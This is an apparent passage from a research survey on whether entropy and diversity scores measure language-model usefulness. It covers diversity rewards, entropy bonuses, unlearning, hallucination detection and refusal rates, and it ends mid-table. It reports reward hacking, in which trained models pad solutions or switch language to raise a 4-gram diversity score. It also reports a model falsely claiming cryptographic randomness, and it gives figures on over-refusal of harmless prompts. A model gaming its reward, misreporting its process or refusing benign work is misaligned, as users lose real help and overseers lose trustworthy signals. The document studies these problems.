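A longer answer may be padded, or it may include a step that the shorter one left out. Controlling for length can therefore remove a useful sign of quality, as *What Wins a Vote?* notes about its own analysis.

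## What happens when a model is trained to raise these scores?

Among models that weren't trained on it, a good repetition score often goes with good text, because a model whose writing has broken down tends to repeat itself. Training a model on the score can break this link. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and the easiest ways to raise entropy or an n-gram count, such as padding and random words, don't make an answer more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

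Choosing among finished models by their score can have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues tested nine methods for making models unlearn information about real people. Six of the models still gave some correct answers about people they should have remembered. Among those six, the model with the highest token entropy (0.90) also had the highest correctness (0.49). The other three, the refusing models described earlier, had even higher token entropy but gave no correct answers. Choosing the model with the highest token entropy from all nine would therefore have selected one of these refusing models.

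### Rewarding unusual wording

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or another model gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. If the reward covers only quality, the answers tend to become alike. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tried to prevent this with a method called DARLING, which multiplies two scores:

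$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) \times \mathrm{Div}(y_i)$$

Here $r$ is the quality of answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$, and Div is the share of the other answers to the same prompt that differ from $y_i$ in meaning. In one of their examples, two of four jokes about programming play on the word "bug", and the other two each use a different idea. The "bug" jokes each have a diversity of 2/3, and the others each have a diversity of 1. If all four jokes had a quality of 0.9, each "bug" joke would get a reward of 0.6 and each of the others would get 0.9.

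A trained classifier decides whether two answers mean the same thing. To see whether counting words would work as well, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier's score with

$$\mathrm{Div}_{\text{4-gram}}(y_i) = \frac{\text{number of different 4-grams found only in } y_i}{\text{number of all 4-grams in } y_i}$$

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 mathematics problems with each reward. Quality was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earned nothing, however unusual. They sampled 256 answers to each problem in four sets of competition mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except in the last column, which estimates how often at least one of 128 attempts at a problem would be correct, averaged over the four sets.

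| Reward | AIME | HMMT | OlympiadBench | Brumo | Average | One of 128 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 19.51 | 7.14 | 42.27 | 24.66 | 23.40 | 53.42 |
| Correctness × 4-gram diversity | 17.44 | 6.95 | 40.03 | 25.55 | 22.49 | 54.46 |
| Correctness × difference in meaning | 20.06 | 10.32 | 45.53 | 31.73 | 26.91 | 61.04 |

The 4-gram reward lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points. Three of the four sets have only 30 problems each, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it suggests the reward didn't help. Li and colleagues also found that the model often switched to another language or wrote about how difficult the problem was. In the example they print, it gives its final answer and then adds sections on the tough parts, what it learned, similar problems, and a difficulty rating for this one.

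Adding comments to a solution can raise its diversity score without changing the mathematics. Suppose a 200-word solution has 197 four-word runs, and 40% of them occur in no other answer. Adding 200 words of comments that no other answer contains brings the total to 397 runs, about 279 of them unique, so diversity rises from 0.40 to 0.70. Multiplying diversity by correctness doesn't prevent this, because the program that tests correctness checks only the final answer.

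The semantic classifier is harder to exploit this way. For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained it on pairs of solutions that a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had labelled as using the same or different strategies. Finding a second way to solve the problem should therefore raise the reward, but adding comments after the answer or changing the language shouldn't raise it much, because the strategy stays the same. The classifier agreed with the larger model's labels on 89% of 200 new pairs, so it still makes errors that training could take advantage of.

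The 4-gram reward did less harm on open-ended requests. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts from real users, using a reward model to score quality, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model's length-adjusted win rate was 53.8% when trained with the 4-gram reward, 55.2% with DARLING, and 52.6% when trained for quality alone with the same reward scaling.

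The models trained with the two diversity rewards differed more in how many distinct ideas they produced. On NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that call for varied answers, both models had a distinct-4 of about 96%. But the 4-gram model averaged 3.6 answers with different meanings per prompt, about a third fewer than the DARLING model's 5.5.

Even the semantic reward may have encouraged padding. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it named three different shops in four answers, but gave reasons each time. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, the trained model chose 53 twice, and in three of its four answers it claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which is almost certainly false. Li and colleagues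 present these examples as evidence of greater variety, but the added explanations may also have helped similar answers count as different.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that tying diversity to correctness still matters. Its method rewards a correct solution for how much it adds to the range of solutions in its group. When the researchers removed the link to correctness, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 43.6%, while a model judge's diversity score fell only from 2.58 to 2.47. A version that added a diversity bonus to the correctness reward reached 48.2% accuracy, but Chen and colleagues warn that such a bonus can still favour variety unrelated to correctness.

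### Entropy bonuses and incoherent text

An older way to preserve variety is to reward predictive entropy directly. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes successful answers more likely, so the model can soon put nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Researchers call a sharp early drop in entropy "entropy collapse". Training compares several answers to the same problem, so the model has little to learn from once the answers are nearly identical.

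The usual remedy is an entropy bonus. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, write the quantity that training maximises as

$$J = J_{\text{PO}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

where $J_{\text{PO}}$ is the ordinary objective based on rewards, $H_t$ is the predictive entropy at step *t* of an answer with *T* tokens, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus.

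The bonus is meant to make the model consider other sensible continuations, but it can reward nonsense more. Take a model that is certain of the next token, with an entropy of 0 bits. If it divides its probability equally between two good tokens, the entropy rises to 1 bit. If it keeps 90% on the first token and spreads the other 10% evenly over 150,000 others, the entropy rises to 2.2 bits. The second change earns more than twice the bonus but makes about one token in ten random.

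*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary have a probability above one in a million at a given step. In the gradient of the entropy bonus, which training uses to adjust the model, each token's probability has a weight of size $|1 + \log p|$. With natural logarithms, the weight is 0.3 for a token with a probability of one half and 12.8 for a token at one in a million. Hu and colleagues note that the actual change to the model also depends on the network and the training algorithm, so these weights show only how strongly the bonus pushes on each probability.

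Experiments confirm that rewarding entropy can ruin a model's text. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.005, entropy rose sharply by step 40. The probabilities for the first token became almost uniform, and the model's solutions turned into largely meaningless strings of tokens. A coefficient of 0.001 avoided this rise. In their main comparison, however, an ordinary entropy bonus raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks only from 44.2% to 44.5%.

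A coefficient that works in one setting can also fail in another. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's reasoning models, describes two training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same entropy bonus. Entropy fell when the training data contained only mathematics and rose excessively when the data also contained code. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar reversal between two datasets at a coefficient of 0.001. In its tests of four coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply in every run and the model collapsed. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on a small budget, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 and exploded in later versions.

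More successful methods limit where entropy can rise or how far. Jiang and colleagues compute the bonus only over the most probable tokens, and only at the steps where the model is least certain. They also replace "more is better" with a target:

$$L = (\bar{H} - H_a)^2$$

$\bar{H}$ is the average entropy over the selected steps, and $H_a$ is its value at the start of training. Training now penalizes entropy that is too high as much as entropy that is too low, which fits the earlier finding that text quality peaks at a middle level of surprise. Average accuracy rose to 46.1%.

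Hu and colleagues instead look for variety across answers. They add a random number to some training prompts, then train the model to be more certain of its answer for each number while letting different numbers lead to different answers. On the four models they tried, average accuracy was 0.2 to 4.0 points higher than with ordinary training.

Predictive entropy is also a poor guide to how well such training is going. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that its correlation with performance varied greatly between tasks, and that it was not a reliable proxy for performance on most benchmarks.

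### Opposite entropy targets in unlearning

Unlearning researchers train on entropy too, though they disagree about which way to push it. Yuan and colleagues count high text entropy as utility on questions the model should still know, but push its predictive entropy as high as possible on those it should forget. Their loss, which training minimises, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, U)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

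$P_t$ is the model's probability distribution for token *t*, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $P_t$ is from $U$. Here it equals $\log K - H(P_t)$, so lowering it raises the entropy $H(P_t)$. It reaches its minimum of zero when every token is equally likely, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point. The second term is ordinary training on the answers the model should keep, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

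The two uses of entropy don't conflict, because they apply to different questions. Yuan and colleagues also leave text entropy out of their forgetting score, since a model trained this way may produce random content. Besides the repeated letter described earlier, their paper shows a jumble of fragments from several alphabets, which would have high text entropy.

The table shows some of their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after it was trained to forget 20 real people. Token entropy and correctness are measured on answers to questions about other people. The last column averages the scores on five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic and truthfulness.

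| Method | Token entropy | Correctness | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.885 | 0.628 | 0.566 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.902 | 0.490 | 0.529 |
| Learned refusal, with a term that protects other answers | 0.867 | 0.438 | 0.499 |
| Learned refusal | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.493 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.836 | 0.128 | 0.391 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.816 | 0.483 | 0.368 |

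Maximising entropy preserved general ability better than any other method tested, with an average score of 0.529 compared with 0.566 for the original model. The largest loss was on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where the score fell from 0.755 to 0.695. Token entropy rose slightly after unlearning, wrongly suggesting an improvement, while the share of correct answers fell by more than a fifth. This may be because training the model towards uniform predictions also made its answers about the people it should have remembered more varied and less accurate.

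Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, push entropy the other way. They worry that a model may hide a forgotten fact in its most likely answer but reveal it when someone samples many answers. They therefore lower predictive entropy on the forgotten questions, so that the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and raise it slightly on the retained ones:

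$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\bar{H}] + \lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\bar{H}], \qquad \lambda_f > 0,\ \lambda_r < 0$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the loss of an existing unlearning method, and $\bar{H}$ is the average predictive entropy over an answer. Training minimises the total, so the positive weight lowers entropy and the negative weight raises it.

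They then report diversity, measured as 1 minus self-BLEU, on questions about real authors and world facts that they hadn't used in training. Lowering entropy on the forgotten questions also reduced diversity on these questions. A sufficiently negative $\lambda_r$ brought diversity back above that of the same unlearning method without entropy terms. They partly trained for this result, because raising predictive entropy on one set of questions will tend to make sampled answers to similar questions more varied.

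Scholten and colleagues measure model utility separately rather than treating this diversity as usefulness. They trained models with randomly chosen weights on the entropy terms and found no relation between those weights and utility. Diversity would therefore have been a poor substitute for utility in their experiments. It would also be hard to interpret on factual questions, because varied answers about a country's capital might differ only in wording, or some might be wrong.

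### When a trained-for score still counts as evidence

A high score is good evidence that training changed what it was meant to change. For example, the diversity result of Scholten and colleagues shows that their extra term offset a side effect, and did so on new questions. But that result would be weak evidence that the answers had become better, because a habit such as adding comments after every answer raises the score even on new questions.

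A second measure helps if a model can't raise both with the same trick. Counting answers with different meanings showed the weakness of the 4-gram reward, which distinct-4 did not. DARLING's NoveltyBench result is less independent than it looks, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human annotations as the benchmark's classifier. The mathematics results are stronger evidence, since padding can't make a wrong final answer right.

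Low scores remain informative after training that rewards variety, because such a reward is unlikely to make a model repeat itself. The same limits apply when researchers use token entropy to choose a learning rate or a stopping point. They can report the chosen model's entropy as a check for loops, but to show that the model is still useful, they need a measure that played no part in the choice, such as accuracy on benign questions.

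## Does a more certain model help its users less?

If predictive entropy is a proxy for usefulness, a fall in entropy must count as a loss of usefulness. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant tests this assumption, because it greatly lowers entropy and is meant to make the model more helpful.

### What assistant training does to entropy

Cheng, Tian and Xu, in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared the untuned ("base") and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They took 100 prompts from each of four tasks (mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing) and sampled 100 outputs per prompt at temperature 1. Their measure, canopy entropy, adds up the predictive entropy along a whole output and averages the totals:

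$$\mathrm{CE}^{*} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the length of an output, and $H_t$ is the predictive entropy at step *t*, including the model's uncertainty about whether to stop. The name comes from picturing all possible outputs as the branches of a tree. Dividing by the average length and taking the exponential gives the effective number of options per token:

$$\mathrm{GenPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{CE}^{*}}{\mathbb{E}[N]}\right)$$

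The table shows some of the results, with total entropy in natural logarithms.

| Task and model | Options per token, base | Options per token, tuned | Total entropy, base | Total entropy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 1.23 | 1.17 | 55.7 | 40.5 |
| Mathematics, Gemma-3-12B | 4.56 | 1.16 | 487 | 56.7 |
| Coding, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.16 | 1.27 | 326 | 126 |
| Stories, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.40 | 2.93 | 1320 | 471 |
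| Stories, Gemma-3-12B | 7.98 | 2.22 | 692 | 892 |

The number of options per token fell in all 12 combinations of model and task. For Gemma on mathematics, the fall was equivalent to going from 2.2 bits per token to 0.2, which would count as severe damage under the proxy.

Cheng and colleagues did not grade the outputs. They rely on earlier research for the claim that tuning makes models more helpful, and they note that entropy doesn't directly measure factual accuracy or human preferences. The comparison by Wang, Yang and colleagues described earlier provides some of the missing evidence, since tuning made Llama-3-8B's answers less varied but raised their quality scores. Some of the base models' variety was also of little use, because they often continued a story prompt for a few lines instead of writing the story it requested.

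Total entropy can rise even when entropy per token falls. For Gemma's stories, the total rose by 29% while entropy per token fell by more than half. Judging from these figures, its average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120, so small amounts of uncertainty added up over a longer text. A study could therefore report that the same training raised or lowered entropy, depending on whether it measured the total or the average per token.

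The remaining entropy also corresponded more closely to differences in meaning. Cheng and colleagues used numerical representations of the texts to measure how far apart in meaning the 100 outputs for each prompt were. They estimated how this distance changed with entropy per token, controlling for task, model family and length. The slope was 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for tuned ones. At the same average entropy and length, though, the tuned models' outputs were less varied in meaning. A base model and a tuned model with equal entropy can therefore give users different amounts of variety.

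### Uncertainty and invented facts

On factual questions, high entropy is often a warning that an answer may be false. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) studies "confabulations", which are false answers that change arbitrarily when a model is asked the same question again. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the correct protein variant in one answer and a wrong one in the next.

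Ordinary entropy is a blunt tool for finding these cases, because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outputs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning before computing entropy:

1. They sample ten answers to the same question.
2. A language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. If so, the answers go into the same group.
3. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

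If $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of meaning *c* for question *x*, the semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, semantic entropy can be estimated from the share of answers with each meaning. Ten differently worded answers that all name Paris have a semantic entropy of 0. If seven answers about sotorasib name one protein variant and three name another, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits.

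Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average, and ordinary entropy scored 0.691, so higher entropy tended to accompany mistakes even without grouping answers by meaning. On questions like these, counting higher entropy as greater usefulness would tend to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

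The grouping step can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in one answer and 1 October 1998 in others, the method put the answers into separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

A more serious limitation is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, perhaps because its training data contained a common misconception. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) targets this weakness with a different measure of uncertainty. When semantic entropy indicated confidence, the new measure was more than 13% better on average at separating right answers from wrong ones.

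Checking longer answers claim by claim doesn't remove the problem. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 answers to the same prompt, labels whether each one supports, contradicts or is neutral towards a claim, and computes the entropy of the labels. If all 25 answers supported a false claim, the entropy would still be 0.

These results come from comparing questions put to the same model, so they don't show what a change in entropy means after a safety intervention. If entropy on factual questions falls, evaluators have to check the answers to tell whether the model has become more reliable or has settled on a single wrong answer.

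### Training a model to be more certain

If correct answers tend to have low entropy, rewarding low entropy might produce more of them. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, with no other reward and no answer key. They reversed the entropy bonus, so that responses with lower average predictive entropy earned more reward.

The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved after training with different rewards. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, MATH500 contains competition problems, and AIME contains 30 harder ones.

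| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.906 | 0.762 | 0.110 |
| Random | 0.910 | 0.774 | 0.156 |
| Correct answer format | 0.913 | 0.774 | 0.156 |
| Low entropy | 0.911 | 0.823 | 0.270 |

The format reward is an important control because a model can lose points by putting the right answer in the wrong place. Better formatting explains only part of the gains on MATH500 and AIME, but Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the test problems, without the answers. Only GSM8K had separate training problems, and there the low-entropy reward did no better than the format reward for this model. For a weaker model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the low-entropy reward raised the GSM8K score from 0.381 to 0.492, while the format reward raised it only to 0.393.

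Other researchers have found gains with even less intervention. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) lowered entropy by adjusting the logits as the model wrote, without changing its weights. Qwen-32B then matched or exceeded GPT-4o on SciCode, a difficult programming benchmark. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports substantial gains from about ten training steps on a single problem, with no answer provided. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) instead trains a model to lower its semantic entropy, so that its answers agree in meaning.

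Training a model to be more certain can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on whether its most common answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and each of two wrong answers 20% of the time. Training it to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy from 60% to 100%. If the most common answer is instead wrong and the right one has a probability of 20%, the same training lowers accuracy from 20% to 0. Entropy falls from 1.37 bits to 0 in both cases.

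This weakness often appears with longer training. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested models that blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Models that started with high entropy improved, including the base model (0.812), while the instruction-tuned model (0.377) improved little or not at all. The paper attributes most of the gains in the first 20 steps to better formatting and finds that reasoning later deteriorated as the models became overconfident. According to *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that summarises this work, base models at first rivalled those trained on checked answers but later fell below their own starting scores.

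Later papers describe the same problem with self-certainty, a related reward based on how concentrated a model's predictions are. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) points out that self-certainty doesn't depend on correctness, so maximising it can reinforce mistaken reasoning. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) cites three studies in which accuracy rose early in training on such rewards and then declined, and its own method uses the signal selectively.

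Training for higher entropy can also raise scores, despite the dangers of entropy bonuses described earlier. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang reports that an entropy bonus with no reward for correct answers improved a small model's MATH500 performance by 27.4%. A rise or fall in entropy therefore doesn't show whether a model became better at solving problems.

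### Why refusals lower the average

Safety interventions bring a further complication, because they often change how many requests a model refuses. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, measured predictive entropy in the replies of four models to 1,000 attack prompts. Safe replies had lower entropy than harmful ones in every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.477 and 1.161. (They don't state the base of their logarithms, so these values may not be in bits.)

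The gap also appeared when Shen and colleagues sorted the tokens by function. Words that acknowledge a risk had the lowest entropy, general words were in the middle, and words that signal willingness to help had the highest. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which trains models repeatedly on a small number of refusal patterns.

Average entropy therefore depends partly on the refusal rate. Suppose refusals have an entropy of 0.477 and other replies have 1.161, as in the Llama results. If the model refuses 10% of requests, average entropy is 1.09. If it refuses 50%, the average is 0.82, a quarter lower, although neither type of reply has changed. The model would be better if the additional refusals were all to harmful requests and worse if they were all to benign ones.

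Shen and colleagues then rewarded low entropy during training, using 15,000 unlabeled prompts. The share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, three of the trained models had win rates of 51.9%, 50.5% and 48.5% against the original models, where 50% means no change. Lower entropy on safety prompts evidently did little harm to ordinary conversation, but ordinary instructions are a weak test for over-refusal, which mainly affects harmless requests that sound dangerous.

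Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested such requests, including one that asks how to blow up a balloon. They trained four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. In one version of the safety examples, each answer began with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explained the danger. Another version kept only the explanation. They then measured the predictive entropy of the first token on 250 prompts of each type. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

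| Prompts | Entropy after training with stock refusals | Entropy after training with explanations only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding (XSTest) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary (AlpacaEval) | 0.62 | 0.76 |

On the harmless XSTest prompts, the model trained with stock refusals gave a proper answer 39% of the time, compared with 71% for the other model. Here the model with low entropy was in fact less helpful, which is consistent with using entropy as a proxy for helpfulness. The pattern was similar in all four models.

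The other two rows show that this is weak support for a general rule. Both Llama models complied with only 2% of the AdvBench requests, so they were equally safe despite a very large difference in entropy. On ordinary prompts, the entropies were close, so a study that measured entropy only there would have missed most of the effect. First-token entropy seems mainly to reflect whether a model has learned a fixed opening.

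The repetitive wording of safety data probably encourages such openings. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from three safety datasets with answers to general instructions, using about 100,000 examples from each. The scores are statistics of the training text, not predictive entropies.

| Dataset | Text entropy of single words | Distinct-2 |
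|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 9.18 | 0.048 |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 0.103 |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 11.11 | 0.152 |
| Tülu 3, general part | 12.05 | 0.205 |

The abstract presents the WildJailbreak figures as figures for safety data in general, but the other two safety sets are less extreme. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data. As the share rose from 0 to 40%, the reported rate of false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% to 84%. A rate of 63% is surprisingly high for a model trained without safety examples. The experiment varied the amount of safety data but not its wording, so it can't show that repetition caused the refusals.

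Kim and Kim tested this more directly. When they replaced the stock refusal with 15 different phrasings and kept the explanations the same, Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of the XSTest prompts instead of 39%. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B also improved, but Gemma-2-9B did not. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama-3.1-8B answered only 44% of the prompts, far fewer than with the explanations alone. A fixed opening can apparently cause false refusals even when it contains no refusal.

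### How much entropy a question calls for

A model that knows the capital of Australia should name Canberra every time, which means an entropy of 0 bits over its possible answers. (The entropy of its tokens can be higher, because it may word the answer in several ways.) A model simulating a fair die should give each number a probability of one sixth:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} \tfrac{1}{6}\log_2\tfrac{1}{6} = \log_2 6 \approx 2.58 \text{ bits}$$

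Current training can leave a model far too certain for the second request. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts of this kind, asked for only the result, and took five samples per prompt. They also tried versions that specified the distribution, for example by asking for a "fair" die. The table shows GPT-4.1's entropy in bits.

| Request | Correct entropy | Plain prompt | Prompt with "fair" |
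|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0083 |
| Roll a six-sided die | 2.58 | 0.279 | 0.447 |

Both models answered "heads" and "4" every time. Each answer is valid on its own, so both models would get full marks on a test that grades each reply separately. But someone using either model as the die in a board game would notice within a few turns that every roll is a 4.

Averaging over a mixed set of questions hides such errors. If half the questions ask for capitals and half ask for die rolls, a perfect model has an average entropy of 1.29 bits. A model that always rolls a 4 and picks at random among six cities for every capital has the same average. Checking the entropy of each question against its correct value would catch this model, but it wouldn't guarantee good answers. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital has the required 0 bits, and one that rolls the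 numbers 7 to 12 with equal probability has the required 2.58.

Dice and capitals are unusual in having a correct value. For a story or a matter of opinion, many answers can be good, and no formula gives the probability each should have.

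## When is variety part of helpfulness, and can it be measured without rewarding noise?

Variety is part of helpfulness when users want several different answers, as they usually do when they ask for story ideas. Someone who asks for a headline may need only one good answer. When a request calls for variety, a safety intervention that reduces it makes the model somewhat less useful, even if each answer is still good. This kind of variety is hard to measure without also rewarding errors and nonsense.

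### Where one good answer isn't enough

In *NoveltyBench* (2025), Zhang, Diddee and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023. All five printed answers recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while eight people asked the same question named eight different cars. A single buyer loses little, but if millions ask, they all get the same advice. On contested political or moral questions, similar uniformity would give everyone a single point of view. Variety also matters when a program samples many attempts at a problem and keeps whichever one passes a test, because repeating the same wrong answer doesn't improve the chance of passing.

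In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety assistant training removes. They drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. Their main measure was semantic diversity, the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The finished reasoning model kept 38% of the untuned model's semantic diversity, and the finished standard assistant kept 34%. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the reasoning model kept 22%.

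On story prompts, a length-corrected version of distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for the reasoning model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. After training, the model used a wider range of words to tell more similar stories. A model judge still preferred its stories to the untuned model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so a test that grades one story at a time would have shown only an improvement.

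Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did not hurt users. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as word limits, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, compared with only 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. On school arithmetic, the reasoning model answered 93% of problems correctly on a single attempt and the untuned model 56%, but within 16 attempts every model found a correct answer for 94% to 97% of them.

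It is less clear whether safety training causes the narrowing. The largest drop, 62%, came when the reasoning model learned from answers written by just two other models. The standard assistant learned from a broader mix and was 38% below the untuned model after the same stage. The comparison is complicated because the standard assistant had started from the reasoning model's weights, but narrow training data seems to matter a good deal. Safety data full of stock refusals is also narrow, so it may well have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't isolate that effect.

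### Why the same variation can be a merit or a fault

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts tasks into four contexts by what the answer is for.

| Context | Aim | What variation usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Correct facts and reasoning | Error or inconsistency |
| Interactional | Usefulness and interest to the user | Creativity and choice |
| Societal | Fair representation of people | Coverage of different groups and views |
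| Safety | Keeping to limits however the user words the request | A gap in the defences |

The value of variation depends largely on how many acceptable answers there are. A question about a capital city has one, so any answer that differs in substance is wrong. A request for a story has countless good answers, and a model that keeps giving the same one misses the rest. A model that makes every doctor in its stories a man also gives a false picture of doctors, even if each story is fine by itself. But a model that refuses a request for bomb instructions nine times out of ten still fails on safety, because the attacker can ask again.

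One request can belong to several contexts, as in Dhingra's example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drugs and the warnings about dangerous doses should be the same every time, but the range of treatments should be broad. Distinct-n would rise if the model suggested physiotherapy as well as medicine, but also if it gave a different maximum dose in each answer.

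The contexts can also conflict during training. Dhingra cites research in which reward models used for safety training gave lower scores to African American English. The framework helps researchers identify such conflicts but doesn't provide a way to resolve them.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight types according to which differences between outputs are useful. For a mathematics problem, a useful difference is a new solution strategy that reaches the same final answer. For a story, it is a new plot, genre or setting, and for advice, another point of view. For a question with one correct answer, no difference is useful.

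To test this scheme, Jain and colleagues had eleven people label 105 pairs of answers as the same or meaningfully different, then compared the majority labels with several automatic measures. Vocabulary overlap had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the human labels, and embedding distance had 0.78. Model judges given a description of which differences matter for each type of task reached 0.90 to 0.94. The test was small, with 15 pairs for each of seven task types, and the judges were given the correct type in advance. Still, it suggests that much of the error in general diversity scores comes from applying one definition of difference to every task.

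A model's entropy is a poor guide to how much variety a prompt allows. *Generation space size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly allows more answers than the other, such as "Name a river" and "Name a river in Brazil". A good measure should be higher for the broader prompt. Across five models, predictive entropy ranked 42% to 61% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best measures, which reflect how widely the embeddings of ten sampled answers are spread, ranked 59% to 75% correctly. Some of the errors may come from the models rather than the measures, since a model can actually give more varied answers to the narrower prompt.

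### Variety of wording and variety of content

Tevet and Berant had already separated variety in wording from variety in content in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They used two tests, each covering three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word opening.

In the decoding test, language models generated sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. A diversity score passes if it rises with temperature. In the content test, crowdworkers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content, then rephrased one of them five times. This produced 100 sets with varied content and 100 with similar content for each task. A score passes if it is higher for the varied sets. Other crowdworkers gave each set ten diversity ratings from 1 to 5.

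The table gives each measure's rank correlation with temperature in the first test and with the type of set in the second. Distinct-n is an average over sequences of one to five words.

| Test and measure | Story endings | Reddit replies | Three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
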